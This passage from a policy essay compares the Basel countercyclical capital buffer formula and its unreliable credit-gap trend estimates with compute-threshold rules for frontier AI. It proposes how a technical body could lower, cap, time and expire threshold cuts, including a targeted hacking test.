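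Authorities have used their freedom mostly to require more capital than the formula does. The Bank of England required a buffer of 1 percent from November 2018, although the formula gave zero, and cut it to zero on 11 March 2020, as the pandemic reached Britain. The formula tracks credit booms, which have nothing to do with pandemics, so a regulator that had followed it would have had no buffer to release. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) now explicitly allows a positive buffer in ordinary times, as protection against sudden shocks from any source.

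### Why the formula's readings do not last

The weak part of the Basel formula is the trend. Authorities calculate it with a Hodrick-Prescott filter, a statistical method that draws a smooth curve through a series of numbers. Each new quarter of data changes the whole curve, including the trend estimates for earlier years. A gap that looked alarming may later disappear even though nobody has corrected the underlying figures.

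Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, measured this for the United States. They compared the gap officials would have seen in each quarter from 1980 to 2010 with the gap calculated from the full series. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. They assume officials would act when the real-time gap was in the top tenth of its historical range. In those quarters, the later estimate agreed at most 40 percent of the time, whichever method they used to find the trend. Many of the methods gave false alarms between 2001 and 2003. A buffer of 2 percent in late 2001 could have left banks up to $58.8 billion short of capital during a weak recovery.

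The problem also occurs outside the United States. *Basel III Credit-to-GDP Gaps and the Origins of Their Unreliability* (Quast, 2022) examined 43 countries and found that 37 percent of the time, credit first estimated to be above its trend was later estimated to be below it, or the reverse. When revisions changed the recommended capital buffer, which ranges from 0 to 2.5 percent, the average change was 0.73 percentage points. For Brazil, the formula would have required extra capital from 2008 until about 2017, a period in which later estimates put credit well below its trend.

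*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts many of the criticisms of the formula but finds that the gap is a robust single indicator of growing financial weakness across many countries and crises. The two positions are compatible because an indicator can be good on average at warning of crises and still be wrong too often for a regulator to follow it automatically. The Basel Committee treats the gap as this kind of indicator.

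AI thresholds that rely on an estimated trend face the same difficulty. Mythos Preview's seven-month lead is also a gap between the latest observation and a fitted line. The lead will look smaller if the next few models are equally strong, because researchers will draw a steeper line, and larger if those models are weaker. The interval of 3 to 13 months covers some of this uncertainty, but a formula would need a single number.

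Quast's remedy is to replace the trend with the change in the ratio over the previous two years. That figure changes later only if a statistical office corrects the old data. For a legislature regulating AI, the calendar date and the verified size of a past training run are equally stable inputs. An efficiency estimate is less stable because it can change whenever researchers add models or benchmarks.

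### Designing an override for AI

The halving formula in the fourth rule uses only the calendar, so nobody can later revise its input or influence it through strategic disclosure. The formula's rate will often be wrong, and the override is meant to correct the cases that matter most.

The technical body should be able to lower the threshold immediately, but raising it above the formula's result should take an ordinary decision with several months' notice. The Basel timing is the opposite, with slow tightening and fast loosening, because the urgent danger in a financial crisis is a requirement that stays too strict and restricts lending. In AI, the urgent danger is a threshold that stays too high. In a treaty, or a federation such as the United States, members could also adopt the one-way rule used for banks, which would let each apply a lower threshold to its own companies but not a higher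 one.

A cap on each cut limits the damage from a false alarm. Covering R1 required cutting the formula's January 2025 value by a factor of 1.8, and seven months of efficiency progress would require a factor of 1.9, so a limit of one halving would have been enough in both cases. It would not have been enough at the upper end of Epoch AI's interval, where 13 months of progress would require a factor of 3.3. Two cases are also a weak basis for a limit. Quast argues that the Basel formula looks plausible for the United States partly because its designers fitted it to American crises, and a cap fitted to R1 could have the same flaw. The law should therefore let the body halve the threshold again after three months if it publishes new evidence, and let the legislature approve a larger cut at any time.

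The formula can determine how long a cut lasts. If the formula halves the threshold each year, an extra halving by the body moves the schedule forward by one year. The body holds the threshold at the new level for 12 months, until the formula gives the same number and applies again. In the table, the February 2025 cut makes no difference after February 2026. The threshold never jumps back to its old level, and no country or company can undo the cut by waiting, as it could under the 30-day emergency power in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

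This duration suits a jump that is ordinary progress arriving early. But if a new method lowers compute requirements permanently and progress then continues at the usual rate, the threshold should stay below the original schedule for good. The body would not know at first which kind of jump it faced, but it would have a year to find out and could then propose a new schedule. If the evidence turns out to be wrong sooner, the body should be free to withdraw the cut, which returns the threshold to the formula's value and no higher.

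Repeated cuts can handle a moderate acceleration. If efficiency improves 7.2-fold a year, as METR's figure for all developers implies, the body has to halve the threshold about every four months. At 27-fold, it would have to halve it every ten or eleven weeks, which a three-month minimum interval would prevent. A second cut within a year should therefore oblige the legislature to reconsider the rate. Until it does, the old formula and the latest cut remain in force, so legislative delay does not leave the threshold at its original level.

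A large company could still try to provoke a threshold cut that burdens only its smaller rivals. Anyone should be allowed to submit evidence, but before acting on it, officials should have to reproduce the result on a model that people can obtain or that a developer plans to release. A company could also hide an efficient method to avoid a cut, which is harder to prevent and would require officials to have the right to inspect training records.

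The body needs a separate power to respond to an unexpected kind of capability. When a lending boom is confined to mortgages, the Basel Committee suggests tools aimed at that sector, including a sectoral buffer, because these are more effective and have fewer side effects than raising the capital requirement for every loan. The equivalent for Mythos Preview is the hacking test. The body could impose it within days on new models from developers that already have frontier models under the law, and extend it to others once the test is ready.

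No schedule will ever supersede a new criterion of this sort, so the criterion needs an expiry date. A year would give legislators time to decide whether to make it permanent. Thirty days would have been too short in 2026, when outside researchers took about nine weeks from the announcement of Mythos Preview to publish a reliable estimate of how unusual the model was.
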